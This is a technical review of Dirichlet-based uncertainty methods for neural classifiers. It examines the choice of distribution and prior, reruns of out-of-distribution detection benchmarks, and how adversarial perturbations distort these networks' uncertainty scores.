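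## Is the Dirichlet the right distribution over class probabilities?

How the uncertainty responds to data depends on the Dirichlet's precision. The designer also chooses the distribution's shape, and a wrong shape distorts the reported uncertainty even when the precision is sensible. Choosing the shape means choosing both the family of distributions that the network can output and the member of that family that represents ignorance. Nearly every method uses the Dirichlet family and represents ignorance with the flat Dirichlet.

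Published critics mostly object that the Dirichlet family is too limited. Yoon and Kim call the assumption "restrictive", and Toure and Stephens call it strong. Bengs and colleagues describe the resulting uncertainty as largely arbitrary, but they are referring to settings such as λ that control its amount, not to the choice of family. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) comes closest to calling how the Dirichlet represents ignorance arbitrary, because it disputes the usual weight of the prior.

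### One precision for every class

A Dirichlet with mean m and precision α₀ has these variances and covariances:

Var[πₖ] = mₖ(1 − mₖ)/(α₀ + 1) and Cov[πⱼ, πₖ] = −mⱼmₖ/(α₀ + 1)

Once a Dirichlet's mean is set, its precision determines the standard deviation of every class probability. Suppose two models predict (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.85, 0.10), which differ on the first two classes but match on the third. Their mean is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), and the standard deviation of the first class is 0.40. A Dirichlet with that mean and that standard deviation for the first class needs α₀ = 0.2475/0.16 − 1 ≈ 0.55. The third class then has a standard deviation of 0.24, and its probability has a 14% chance of exceeding 20%. If the third class is melanoma, a clinic might call the patient back because of this spread, even though both models give melanoma a probability of 0.10.

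Other ways of fitting the Dirichlet have different problems. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki estimate a precision from each class and average the results. Here the third class has zero variance, so its precision is infinite. The average is therefore infinite too, and the fitted Dirichlet has no uncertainty about the class probabilities. Maximum likelihood, which ensemble distribution distillation uses, gives about Dir(0.70, 0.70, 0.50). Its mean probability for the third class is 26%, although both models give that class 10%.

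The table compares these fits with two richer distributions, a logistic-normal and a mixture of Dirichlets:

| Distribution | Standard deviation, class 1 | Mean, class 3 | Standard deviation, class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two models | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Dirichlet matched to class 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Dirichlet, maximum likelihood | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Logistic-normal | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
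| ½ Dir(85, 5, 10) + ½ Dir(5, 85, 10) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The Dirichlet is also limited because its covariances are always negative, so more probability for one class means less, on average, for each of the others. Suppose a classifier cannot tell whether a blurred photograph shows a vehicle or an animal. One model gives car and truck 45% each and cat and dog 5% each, and another gives the reverse. The probabilities of car and truck rise and fall together, with a covariance of +0.04, but a Dirichlet with the same mean and variances gives them a covariance of −0.013. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), a paper on Earth system science, describes the Dirichlet as flexible because it captures covariance among the classes. The Dirichlet does have covariances, but the network cannot set them independently of the mean and the precision.

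These distortions matter less when an engineer needs only one uncertainty score per input. Ryabinin and colleagues computed Dirichlets from an ensemble and found that they detected unfamiliar photographs as well as the ensemble's disagreement did. The choice of distribution matters most when someone needs to know how uncertain the probability of a particular class is.

### Logistic-normal distributions and mixtures

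Malinin and Gales named two richer alternatives in 2018, the logistic-normal and mixtures of Dirichlets.

A logistic-normal sample is the softmax of logits drawn from a multivariate normal distribution. The covariance matrix of the normal lets some classes vary together while others stay nearly fixed. In the example, a logistic-normal whose log-odds have the same mean and covariance as those of the two models gives the third class a standard deviation of only 0.06. The main drawback is computational, because the mean class probabilities and the entropies have no closed form and require sampling or approximation. A full covariance matrix for 1,000 classes also has 499,500 distinct entries, while a Dirichlet has only 1,000 parameters. Simpler matrices reduce this number but restrict which classes can vary together.

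The mutual information of a mixture of Dirichlets still has an exact formula, because the mixture's mean and expected entropy are weighted averages of those of its components. But the mixture's KL divergence from a fixed target has no exact formula, so the losses used in reverse-KL prior networks and Belief Matching do not carry over directly.

Yoon and Kim use a restricted mixture, the flexible Dirichlet:

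Σₖ pₖ Dir(α + τeₖ)

Here eₖ is a vector with 1 for class k and 0 elsewhere. All the components share the parameters α. Component k has weight pₖ and adds τ to the parameter for class k. The network outputs α, p and τ, a total of 2K + 1 numbers. The mixture in the last row of the table has α = (5, 5, 10), τ = 80 and p = (½, ½, 0). The ordinary Dirichlet is the special case in which τ = 1 and pₖ = αₖ/α₀.

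The flexible Dirichlet solves the problem of having only one precision, but not the problem with covariances. Each component favours a single class, and all components have the same precision, α₀ + τ, so the covariance between the probabilities of two classes is never positive, either within components or between their means. The example of vehicles and animals needs a component that favours car and truck together, which this family does not contain.

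Two of Yoon and Kim's theoretical claims are also too strong. They write that the nonzero entries of p determine the number of peaks, but the special case with τ = 1 has K components and can have a single peak. They also prove that the family is conjugate to class labels, meaning that Bayes' rule turns one flexible Dirichlet into another, but their update wrongly leaves p unchanged. In the example, observing one label for the first class raises the weight of the first component from 50% to 94%, because that component gave the label a probability of 85% and the other gave it 5%. The family is still conjugate, and the mistake barely affects the method because the network outputs p directly, but their Bayesian interpretation, which builds on the lemma, needs correcting.

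Their experiments show a gain from the richer family, though a smaller one than the headline comparison suggests. They trained on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes clean digits with ambiguous ones, and used images of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. These are the detection scores, as areas under the precision–recall curve in percent:

| Method | Detection of clothing images |
|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 92.2 |
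| Softmax, highest class probability | 98.1 |
| Yoon and Kim's network, restricted to a Dirichlet | 97.9 |
| Yoon and Kim's network, flexible Dirichlet | 99.8 |
| DAEDL, a Dirichlet method that uses feature density | 99.4 |

The third row comes from an ablation that fixes τ at 1 and p at the normalised concentration parameters, which makes the output an ordinary Dirichlet. It keeps about 5.7 of the 7.5 points gained over evidential deep learning, and those points probably come from other changes, such as the exponential output function and limits on the size of the network's weights. A good Dirichlet method comes within half a point of the flexible one. The lead is larger on harder data, where the flexible network scored 91.2% at detecting SVHN with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and DAEDL scored 85.5%. The extra outputs made the network only 1.3% slower than evidential deep learning.

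Yoon and Kim also show the output for an ambiguous digit that could be a 7 or a 9. The evidential network gives one overconfident peak, while theirs gives separate peaks for the two digits, which they describe as the model's hesitation. Malinin and Gales rejected a similar shape in 2019 in favour of a single sharp peak at 50/50. Peaks near both corners mean that the digit clearly belongs to one class, but it is uncertain which. A more flexible family can therefore also express the wrong shape, so the loss has to favour the right one during training.

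### Flat over probabilities, uneven over logits

Malinin and Gales justify the flat Dirichlet by the principle of insufficient reason, but which alternatives count as equally likely under that principle depends on the scale. With two classes, a flat distribution over the probability π puts 90% of its mass between 5% and 95%. This range runs from −2.9 to 2.9 in log-odds, the difference between the two logits a neural network computes. A flat distribution over log-odds from −10 to 10 would put only 29% of its mass in that range and the rest on near-certain predictions.

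The flat Dirichlet becomes a worse representation of ignorance as the number of classes grows. With K classes, the probability that some class has more than half the probability is K/2ᴷ⁻¹ under the flat Dirichlet. This is 75% for three classes, 2% for ten and practically zero for 1,000. Most photographs in an image dataset have one obvious class, so a learner who knew nothing about a new photograph would hardly be so sure that it has none. With 1,000 classes, the largest class probability in a draw from the flat Dirichlet averages 0.75%, so the distribution puts nearly all its probability on the classes being almost tied.

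With 1,000 classes, the flat Dirichlet has a total entropy of ln 1000 = 6.91 nats, and a draw from it has an expected entropy of 6.49 nats. The difference, the mutual information, is 0.42 nats, so only 6% of the total counts as epistemic uncertainty, compared with 24% for three classes. The flat Dirichlet's mutual information never exceeds 0.42 nats for any number of classes K, while an ensemble's can reach ln K. An engineer who reads this output for an unfamiliar image would attribute 94% of the uncertainty to label noise.

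### Parameters below 1 for unfamiliar inputs

Nandy, Hsu and Lee represent ignorance differently in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*. For OOD inputs, they propose a Dirichlet with most of its mass near the corners of the simplex, so that its samples resemble the predictions of an ensemble of confident networks that disagree with each other.

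One proposal is to use logits of roughly −5 for OOD inputs and 5 for familiar ones. With ten classes, a logit of −5 for every class makes each Dirichlet parameter e⁻⁵ = 0.0067 and gives a mutual information of 2.21 nats, compared with 0.37 for the flat Dirichlet and a maximum of 2.30. This makes OOD inputs much easier to distinguish from familiar but ambiguous ones. Such small parameters are also less strange than they look, because a Dirichlet approaches a flat distribution over log-odds as its parameters approach zero.

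Nandy and colleagues replaced the reverse-KL loss because, when the target has parameters below 1, one part of the loss pushes the precision up while pushing the individual parameters down. Their own loss controls the precision with a separate term. Directly rewarding high precision on familiar inputs would fail, because precision grows exponentially with the logits, without limit, and would dominate the cross-entropy. They use the average sigmoid of the logits instead. The sigmoid levels off at 0 and 1, so its gradient shrinks when the logits are far from zero, and the cross-entropy then has more influence on training.

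They report consistently better OOD detection, but they changed the loss along with the target, so the improvement does not show which target better represents ignorance. Neither target describes what the classifier should believe about an image of a house number when all its classes are animals and vehicles. The flat target makes all class distributions equally likely, while the corner-heavy one implies that the image clearly belongs to one of the classes, but which one is unknown. The image actually belongs to none of them, and no point on the simplex can represent that. An OOD target is therefore best understood as a signal that the network learns to produce, and judged by how easily a detector can pick it out.

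### How much the prior should weigh

Evidential methods need no OOD target, but they start from a prior that raises a similar question. In subjective logic, the general formula is

αₖ = eₖ + W·aₖ

where eₖ is the evidence for class k, aₖ is the prior probability of the class (the base rate) and W is the prior weight. Setting aₖ = 1/K and W = K gives the usual 1 per class. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* objects that subjective logic requires no such value of W, and that the convention can produce counter-intuitive results.

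Suppose a network finds 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the others. With W = K, that class gets a probability of 99% when there are two classes, 50.5% when there are 100 and 9% when there are 1,000. With W = 2, it gets at least 98% in all three cases. W controls how much the prediction depends on the amount of evidence as well as its proportions. At W = 0, only the proportions matter. The paper recommends tuning W, as the earlier R-EDL paper did. A 2022 article by Jøsang and colleagues instead suggests a small constant such as 2.

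Tuning the prior weight W may add less freedom than it seems to. When the loss includes the full KL penalty, the target for a familiar input adds ν = 1/λ to the labelled class. The target's class probabilities and vacuity depend only on W/ν, so doubling W changes them exactly as doubling λ does, although the precision differs.

R-EDL scored better than evidential deep learning in the comparison by Yoon and Kim. For models trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 90.1%, and the score for detecting SVHN images as unfamiliar rose from 79.1% to 85.0%. But R-EDL also removes the variance term from the loss, so its change to the prior weight may explain only part of the gain. For models trained on CIFAR-100, detection of TinyImageNet images did not improve, with scores of 70.1% and 69.8%.

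Liu and colleagues let the weight depend on the total evidence E:

W = (K + C·K·E)/(1 + K·E)

The total prior weight starts at K when there is no evidence and falls towards a constant C as evidence accumulates. With K = 10 and C = 2, it is down to 2.7 at E = 1. This is strange in Bayesian terms, because a prior should not change with the evidence that updates it. Adding 0.8 units of evidence, spread evenly over the ten classes, lowers the precision from 10 to 3.7. Vacuity falls from 1 to 0.78, as it should, but mutual information rises from 0.37 to 0.77. The two scores therefore move in opposite directions, even though Liu and colleagues treat them as measures of the same quantity. Their proof that the scores agree covers only large precisions.

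The method scored 92.6% at detecting SVHN with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, close to the flexible Dirichlet's 91.2%, though the method's results varied far more between runs. An ordinary Dirichlet with a different prior can therefore match a richer family of distributions on a standard test.

Base rates need not be equal either. Liu and colleagues mention a model for staging liver fibrosis that sets them to the label frequencies. When some classes are rare, this is a more natural way to represent ignorance than equal base rates.

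### The case for the Dirichlet

The main argument for the Dirichlet is conjugacy, meaning that a Dirichlet prior updated with class counts gives a Dirichlet posterior. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki call the result a principled representation of uncertainty. *Evidential Deep Learning* argues more modestly that the Dirichlet is the best choice given that inference must be tractable.

A statistician can use conjugacy to update a Dirichlet with real counts, but a deep classifier predicts its counts instead of observing them. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) argues that a Dirichlet represents uncertainty over class probabilities, but that reading its concentration as calibrated uncertainty requires separate statistical justification. The paper instead measures uncertainty on sets of predictive distributions. Conjugacy doesn't single out the Dirichlet either, since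 mixtures of Dirichlets are also conjugate. The reasons to prefer a single Dirichlet are that its KL divergence has a closed form and the network needs only one output per class.

Bengs and colleagues, the method's best-known critics, nevertheless offer a defence of the flat Dirichlet. A uniform distribution over classes can mean either ignorance or knowledge that the classes are equally likely, whereas a uniform second-order distribution can only mean ignorance, because an input has just one true class distribution. This is a good reason to use second-order distributions, but it does not favour the flat one, since the same reasoning covers a corner-heavy Dirichlet or a logistic-normal. Bengs and colleagues add that a natural uniform prior may not exist when the parameters are unbounded, as the mean is in regression.

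Their theorems would also apply to a family of distributions richer than the Dirichlet, and a network that outputs mixtures would still need something other than single labels to learn how wide those mixtures should be.

### Which data could decide

Several labels per input can provide information about the shape of the distribution over class probabilities. In *Quantifying Intrinsic Uncertainty in Classification via Deep Dirichlet Mixture Networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2019) train a network to output a mixture of Dirichlets on data where each input has at least two labels, such as a scan that two doctors have read. They choose mixtures because these can approximate almost any density. To compute the loss for an input, they average the likelihood of all its labels over the mixture and take the negative log. With one label, this reduces to cross-entropy on the mean, so the loss doesn't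 depend on any other feature of the distribution's shape.

To check their intervals, they needed known class probabilities, so they trained a small network on MNIST digits grouped into two classes and treated its outputs as the true probabilities. They then drew two or three labels for each image from these probabilities. With either number of labels, the mixture network's 95% intervals contained the true probability for 98.2% of the test images, so the intervals were somewhat too wide. The test covers only digits like those in training.

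A few labels per input reveal little about the shape of the distribution over class probabilities. With two classes and two labels per input, the likelihood depends only on the mean and variance of the class probability. A single Beta distribution can match any possible mean and variance, so a mixture cannot fit such data any better. Detecting two separate peaks, for example, would require more labels per input.

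With three or more classes, though, two labels are enough to test the Dirichlet. For two different classes, a Dirichlet implies

P(first label j, second label k) = mⱼmₖ · α₀/(α₀ + 1)

An annotation team could take a group of images that receive the same network output, collect two independent labels for each, and divide the frequency of each pair of different classes by the product of the two class frequencies. If the Dirichlet is right, the ratio is the same for every pair and below 1. If instead half the images in the group follow (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and half follow (0.05, 0.85, 0.10), the ratio is 0.21 for the first two classes and 1 for the first and third. In the example of vehicles and animals, car and truck would have a ratio of 1.64, which no Dirichlet allows. The test covers only variation among images that the network fails to tell apart, which is one part of epistemic uncertainty.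 An engineer with an ensemble can run a similar check without new labels by estimating the precision separately from each class and comparing the estimates.

Labels cannot show whether a flat or a corner-heavy Dirichlet better represents ignorance, because an OOD input has no correct class distribution. That leaves how well each one works as a training target. A fair comparison would keep the network, loss and OOD data the same and change only the target's parameters, from 1 to some smaller value. The experimenters would also have to choose the uncertainty score in advance, because mutual information and differential entropy rank the two Dirichlets in opposite orders.

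## Do these networks recognise unfamiliar and manipulated inputs?

No label gives the right output for an unfamiliar image, so researchers check whether a network's uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Prior networks did very well when their inventors tested them this way on small photographs in 2018 and 2019. Other groups later obtained much weaker results, and evidential methods rank near the bottom of a 2026 benchmark on ImageNet. Small deliberate changes to images can also make a network more uncertain about familiar images than unfamiliar ones.

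### The 2018 and 2019 results

Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar training data. They tested the network on three other collections: the house numbers of SVHN, the scenes of LSUN, and TinyImageNet, whose photographs of objects are the most similar to CIFAR-10. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* they repeated the test with new networks. These are the AUROC values, in percent:

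| Network and year | Uncertainty score | SVHN | LSUN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 2018 | Entropy | 90.8 | 91.4 | 88.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 2018 | Entropy | 90.6 | 90.9 | 89.2 |
| Prior network, forward KL, 2018 | Differential entropy | 98.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| Ensemble of five, 2019 | Mutual information | 89.5 | 93.2 | 90.3 |
| Prior network, forward KL, 2019 | Mutual information | 97.8 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
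| Prior network, reverse KL, 2019 | Mutual information | 98.2 | 95.7 | 95.7 |

The reverse-KL network beat the ensemble on all three datasets, by 2.5 to 8.7 points. The 2019 forward-KL network, which had no auxiliary cross-entropy loss, did worse than the ensemble on LSUN.

The comparison favours the prior networks, because only they saw unfamiliar images during training. In the 2018 results on SVHN, the entropy of the prior network's class probabilities reached 98.2% and differential entropy reached 98.5%, so the second-order distribution added only 0.3 points to a lead of 7.4. It added 0.2 points on LSUN and 0.3 on TinyImageNet. Malinin and Gales attribute these small gains to the distinct classes of CIFAR-10, which leave little data uncertainty, so high entropy mostly indicates unfamiliarity. Their test with noisy digits, where differential entropy was far ahead, supports this explanation.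 But on clean photographs most of the gain probably came from the extra training images. The comparison lacks a plain classifier trained to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes on the same CIFAR-100 images.

Prior networks did not have this advantage in detecting their own mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the highest class probability separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 92.2% for the prior network and 92.4% for the plain network.

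### The failure with CIFAR-100

The 2019 paper also contains a clear failure. Malinin and Gales trained a reverse-KL network with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar data, then compared it with an ensemble of five:

| Unfamiliar test images | Ensemble of five | Prior network, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 78.9 | 84.8 |
| LSUN | 85.6 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | 57.8 |

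The prior network separated LSUN scenes from CIFAR-100 images perfectly, but it did little better than guessing at separating CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100. Malinin and Gales attribute the poor result to the choice of unfamiliar training data and to the classifier, which made many errors on CIFAR-100 and so modelled the familiar images poorly.

The second explanation fits the pattern in the table. A prior network learns to separate two datasets and can use any difference between them to do so. TinyImageNet and LSUN both consist of larger pictures shrunk to the size of CIFAR images, which leaves traces in the fine detail. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of tiny web images, so they share their fine detail and differ mainly in what they show. A network that learned to recognise shrunken pictures would flag every LSUN image and miss CIFAR-10. Malinin and Gales did not test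 this explanation, but it would account for both the 100.0% and the 57.8%.

CIFAR-10 is also hard for any detector to distinguish from CIFAR-100, because its trucks and cats resemble the pickup trucks and leopards in CIFAR-100. The ensemble still reached 76.5% without training on unfamiliar data.

Similarly, on digits, Charpentier and colleagues' prior network detected the kind of unfamiliar images it had trained on far better than other kinds. Using CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar training data for CIFAR-10 worked better because its images lie close to the familiar ones. A boundary tight enough to exclude other small photographs of objects also excludes house numbers. This agrees with Malinin's advice to place the unfamiliar examples just outside the familiar region, but that advice is hard to follow with 100 familiar classes and no neighbouring dataset.

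### Reruns by other researchers

Shen and colleagues, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, trained nine Dirichlet methods with their recommended settings. The table gives the AUROC for eight of them with mutual information as the score, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet |
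|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network, reverse KL | 72.6 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 61.6 |
| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 87.4 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| Posterior Network | 94.4 | 86.3 | 75.9 | 64.4 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 17.8 | 26.3 | 56.4 | 43.5 |
| Evidential deep learning | 96.2 | 86.3 | 68.7 | 73.7 |
| Fisher-EDL, an evidential variant | 91.3 | 86.1 | 71.3 | 74.8 |
| Ensemble distribution distillation | 95.8 | 89.0 | 78.1 | 76.6 |
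| Self-distribution distillation | 89.1 | 83.9 | 62.1 | 71.5 |

The ninth method, bootstrap distillation, scored 97.2% and 89.6% on the two CIFAR-10 tests. Networks that learn from an ensemble or from resampled training sets did best overall, and their lead was larger on CIFAR-100.

The prior network reached 72.6% on the test where Malinin and Gales had reported 98.2%, and its results varied a lot between runs. Shen and colleagues traced much of the gap to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over a group of training images. When they removed these layers from two standard architectures, the prior network's detection improved. They do not explain why, but familiar and unfamiliar images may shift the averages in different directions, so that the averages the network uses at test time fit neither group. The finding matters in practice because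 most large image classifiers use batch normalisation.

The methods based on density estimates had a different problem. The Natural Posterior Network scored 17.8% on SVHN, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually gave house numbers less uncertainty than CIFAR-10 images. To look for the cause in this family of methods, Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network whose encoder mapped each image to a point in a two-dimensional latent space. Uncertainty was low where the training images lay and high elsewhere, as intended, but the encoder placed the unfamiliar images in the same region as the familiar ones. The certainty budget of a Posterior Network limits the evidence in the latent space, so it does not guarantee high uncertainty for unfamiliar images that the encoder places among familiar ones.

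The choice of score changed some results as much as the choice of method. Replacing mutual information with differential entropy raised the Natural Posterior Network's result on SVHN from 17.8% to 67.0%. On CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, changing the score raised the distilled ensemble's result from 76.6% to 83.2%. A researcher who picks the better score after seeing the results will overstate the method's performance.

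Differences in accuracy also confound comparisons of how well these networks detect unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-100, the prior network classified 57.9% of test images correctly and the distilled ensemble 65.0%. Pandey and colleagues found that the original form of evidential deep learning reached only about 36%, nearly 40 points below a softmax classifier. A network that confuses the familiar classes with one another has little basis for recognising inputs from outside those classes. Accuracy does not fully explain detection performance, though, because Belief Matching was the least accurate method in the rerun, at 54.3%, and still detected TinyImageNet images better than the prior network.

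The rerun compares Dirichlet methods only with each other, so it cannot show whether any of them beats an ordinary classifier.

### ImageNet in 2026

The benchmark in *probly* includes that comparison. It uses a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and averages the results over three training runs. In the main detection test, the unfamiliar images are photographs of textures and wildlife pictures from iNaturalist, both quite different from ImageNet. Each image is scored by the method's epistemic uncertainty.

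A deep ensemble clearly beat the single ordinary network. So did CreRL, which represents uncertainty by a set of class distributions instead of a distribution over them. Evidential deep learning and the Posterior Network were among the worst methods. The benchmark also measured selective prediction, in which the classifier gives no answer when its total uncertainty is high. The single ordinary network was hard to beat on this task, and the two evidential methods consistently did worse.

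Dirichlet networks may do worse than ordinary classifiers here because they are hard to train with 1,000 classes, as Pandey and colleagues' work on vanishing gradients suggests. But their main attraction is that they take no more computation to run than an ordinary classifier, so an engineer choosing a method now has little reason to use one that performs worse.

Distillation has also worked poorly at this scale. When Ryabinin and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-O, the student's detection was close to chance, although the ensemble's was not. Results are better on small images. Recent Dirichlet methods by Yoon and Kim and by Liu and colleagues scored above 90% at telling SVHN from CIFAR-10, though on a different metric, the area under the precision–recall curve.

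The benchmark's findings on evidential methods do not directly apply to prior networks, whose training includes unfamiliar images. Malinin and Gales tested prior networks on at most 200 classes, in TinyImageNet, and reported only classification errors for that dataset.

### Training on manipulated images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly to people, to make a network give a wrong answer. If the network gave such inputs a high uncertainty score, the system could reject them. Malinin and Gales (2018) investigated this use of uncertainty in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* and turned it into a training method in their 2019 paper.

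Standard adversarial training uses manipulated images with their correct labels. The 2019 method also gives these images a wider target Dirichlet than natural ones. For a natural image the target might be Dir(101, 1, …, 1), and for a manipulated copy Dir(2, 1, …, 1). With ten classes, the correct class has the highest mean probability under both targets, 92% under the first and 18% under the second. The mutual information is 0.035 nats for the first target and 0.34 for the second, close to the 0.37 of a flat Dirichlet. A network that learned both targets would still predict the correct class for a manipulated image, but with nearly as much uncertainty as for an unfamiliar one.

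Malinin and Gales argue that predicting a Dirichlet makes a network harder to attack. The class probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, but the precision also depends on their absolute size. An attacker who wants to change the predicted class without raising the uncertainty has to control both the differences and the size.

The attackers in this test had full knowledge of the network and tried to switch its prediction to the second most likely class while leaving the uncertainty unchanged. They could change each pixel value by at most 30 on the 0 to 255 scale. The joint success rate counts an attack only if it both changes the predicted class and gets past the detector. It is measured at the detector threshold where the share of natural images wrongly rejected equals the share of attacks that succeed. The worst possible value is 0.5.

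On CIFAR-10, the attack's joint success rate against the prior network was 0.25 after 1,000 steps. It was 0.5 against a plain network, a network with standard adversarial training, and versions of both that used Monte Carlo dropout. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100. Attacks designed on a separately trained copy of the network failed entirely on both datasets.

A rate of 0.25 is still high for a security measure, since a quarter of the attacks succeed even when the detector rejects a quarter of all natural images. The defence mainly makes attacks take more effort, as Malinin and Gales also say. Their evaluation covers only one type of limit on the changes to an image. It also uses attacks that target the class probabilities, because attacks on the whole Dirichlet were harder to optimise and weaker. But the detector uses mutual information, which depends on the precision, so a better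 attack on the precision might reduce the defence's advantage.

### How small changes reverse the scores

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four kinds of Dirichlet network without any special defence: a Posterior Network, a reverse-KL prior network, a distilled ensemble and an evidential network. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two tables of measurements. They measured the size of a change to an input by its radius, the square root of the summed squared changes to all the input values. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.2 typically changes each value by about one brightness level out of 255, which is too little to notice.

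One of their tests manipulates the uncertainty and ignores the predicted class. The aim is to make an unfamiliar image look familiar, or the reverse. The table shows how well differential entropy separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN when only the SVHN images had been manipulated, as the area under the precision–recall curve in percent:

| Network | No change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
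|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 81.8 | 60.5 | 40.7 | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| Prior network, reverse KL | 54.4 | 40.7 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| Distilled ensemble | 82.8 | 72.0 | 57.2 | 20.8 | 15.6 |
| Evidential network | 80.3 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 34.6 | 28.0 |

Unlike the AUROC, this metric has no fixed value for guessing. Kopetzki and colleagues describe the unfamiliar images as the positive class. With the standard test sets of 26,032 SVHN images and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the metric could then never fall below 51%, yet some of their reported values are lower. The values fit a calculation with CIFAR-10 as the positive class. Guessing then scores 28%, and a detector that ranks every image the wrong way round scores 15.4%, the minimum. At a radius of 0.5, three of the four networks scored below guessing. At a radius of 1.0, the distilled ensemble was almost at the minimum, so it gave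 practically every manipulated house number less uncertainty than the real CIFAR-10 images. Manipulating the CIFAR-10 images instead had a similar effect.

The prior network did badly even without manipulation. Kopetzki and colleagues give 10 as the usual target parameter for the labelled class, whereas Malinin and Gales used 101. With ten classes, a value of 10 gives the target for familiar inputs a precision of 19, not much above the flat target's 10.

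Another test measured how well the uncertainty estimates reveal attacks on the predicted class. For CIFAR-10 images attacked at a radius of 0.2, scores for separating manipulated from natural images ranged from 46.9% for the evidential network to 66.9% for the Posterior Network, where guessing gives 50%. Larger changes were harder to detect, although Kopetzki and colleagues had expected the opposite. At a radius of 4.0, the Posterior Network scored 31.2%, close to the minimum of 30.7% for equal numbers of both kinds of image. The attack had moved the images to places where the network was more confident than on natural images. The networks detected weaker, single-step attacks better, as Malinin and Gales had found earlier. On one tabular dataset, the Posterior Network scored 99.0% on the same metric at the largest radius, probably because density estimates work better with a few dozen numbers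 than with an image.

For the third result, Kopetzki and colleagues measured whether low uncertainty indicates a correct answer. The Posterior Network's score fell from 98.7% without manipulation to 7.8% at an attack radius of 0.5. These numbers again make sense only if correct answers are the positive class. An attack that makes nearly all answers wrong leaves few positives, so the score approaches zero even if the uncertainty ranks the remaining answers well. The drop therefore reflects both lower accuracy and less informative uncertainty estimates, and the score doesn't separate the two.

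### Guarantees and repairs

An attack that fails proves little, because a stronger one might succeed. Kopetzki and colleagues therefore also computed guarantees, using a technique called randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, takes the detector's majority verdict, and derives a radius within which no change can alter that verdict. These are the percentages of images that received a correct and guaranteed verdict at the lowest noise level:

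| Network | CIFAR-10 judged familiar | SVHN judged unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 23.6 | 99.3 |
| Prior network, reverse KL | 83.2 | 3.7 |
| Distilled ensemble | 63.7 | 27.9 |
| Evidential network | 53.2 | 54.9 |

No network did well on both. The Posterior Network flagged nearly everything as unfamiliar, and for 74.9% of the CIFAR-10 images its result was wrong and guaranteed not to change. Part of the imbalance may come from the threshold, which Kopetzki and colleagues set separately for each network using validation images.

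Training on manipulated images shifted the imbalance between familiar and unfamiliar images but did not remove it. After training against attacks on the predicted class, the prior network correctly identified 99.8% of the familiar images and none of the unfamiliar ones. After training against attacks on the differential entropy, it correctly identified 1.1% of the familiar images and 99.2% of the unfamiliar ones.

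In their published 2021 version, Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has a minor effect and that median smoothing makes the networks significantly more robust. Median smoothing replaces an uncertainty score with its median over many noisy copies of the input. *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution (2025)* proposes a related fix, C-EDL, for already-trained evidential networks. C-EDL produces several versions of an input, compares the resulting Dirichlets and raises the uncertainty when they disagree. The paper reports better detection of both unfamiliar and manipulated inputs than earlier methods, with no loss of accuracy on familiar ones.

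Both repairs require running the network several times per input. This takes less compute than training an ensemble, but it loses some of the speed that made Dirichlet networks attractive. C-EDL also gets its extra uncertainty from disagreement between predictions, as an ensemble does.

These experiments do not test the defence that Malinin and Gales proposed in 2019, because Kopetzki and colleagues did not train their prior network with wide targets for manipulated images. The two studies are therefore compatible. Undefended Dirichlet networks are easy to mislead, and training a prior network with those targets makes this harder, at least for the attacks that Malinin and Gales tried.

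### Why a good ranking is not enough

The early detection results were the main evidence that Dirichlet uncertainty is meaningful, but detection only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty. Multiplying every Dirichlet parameter that a network outputs by ten leaves the class probabilities unchanged and makes every precision ten times larger, so the ranking by precision and the AUROC stay the same. But for a clear familiar image, this changes Dir(101, 1, …, 1) to Dir(1010, 10, …, 10), which reduces the standard deviation of the top class's probability from 2.6 percentage points to 0.8. At most one of these standard deviations can be the right amount of uncertainty, and we can't use the AUROC to determine which.

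The AUROC for telling two datasets apart also does not measure differences within each one. A network that gives a precision of 110 to every CIFAR-10 image and 10 to every house number has a perfect AUROC, but it gives a typical cat and a strange one the same epistemic uncertainty. Shen and colleagues interpret precision as an energy score, and it would work as one here.

Poor detection, however, is evidence against the uncertainty values. A network that assigns less uncertainty to house numbers than to the animals and vehicles it was built to recognise cannot have the right values for both. The 98% scores of 2018 and 2019 do not measure whether the size of the uncertainty is right, but the ImageNet results and the reversed rankings are direct evidence of error.

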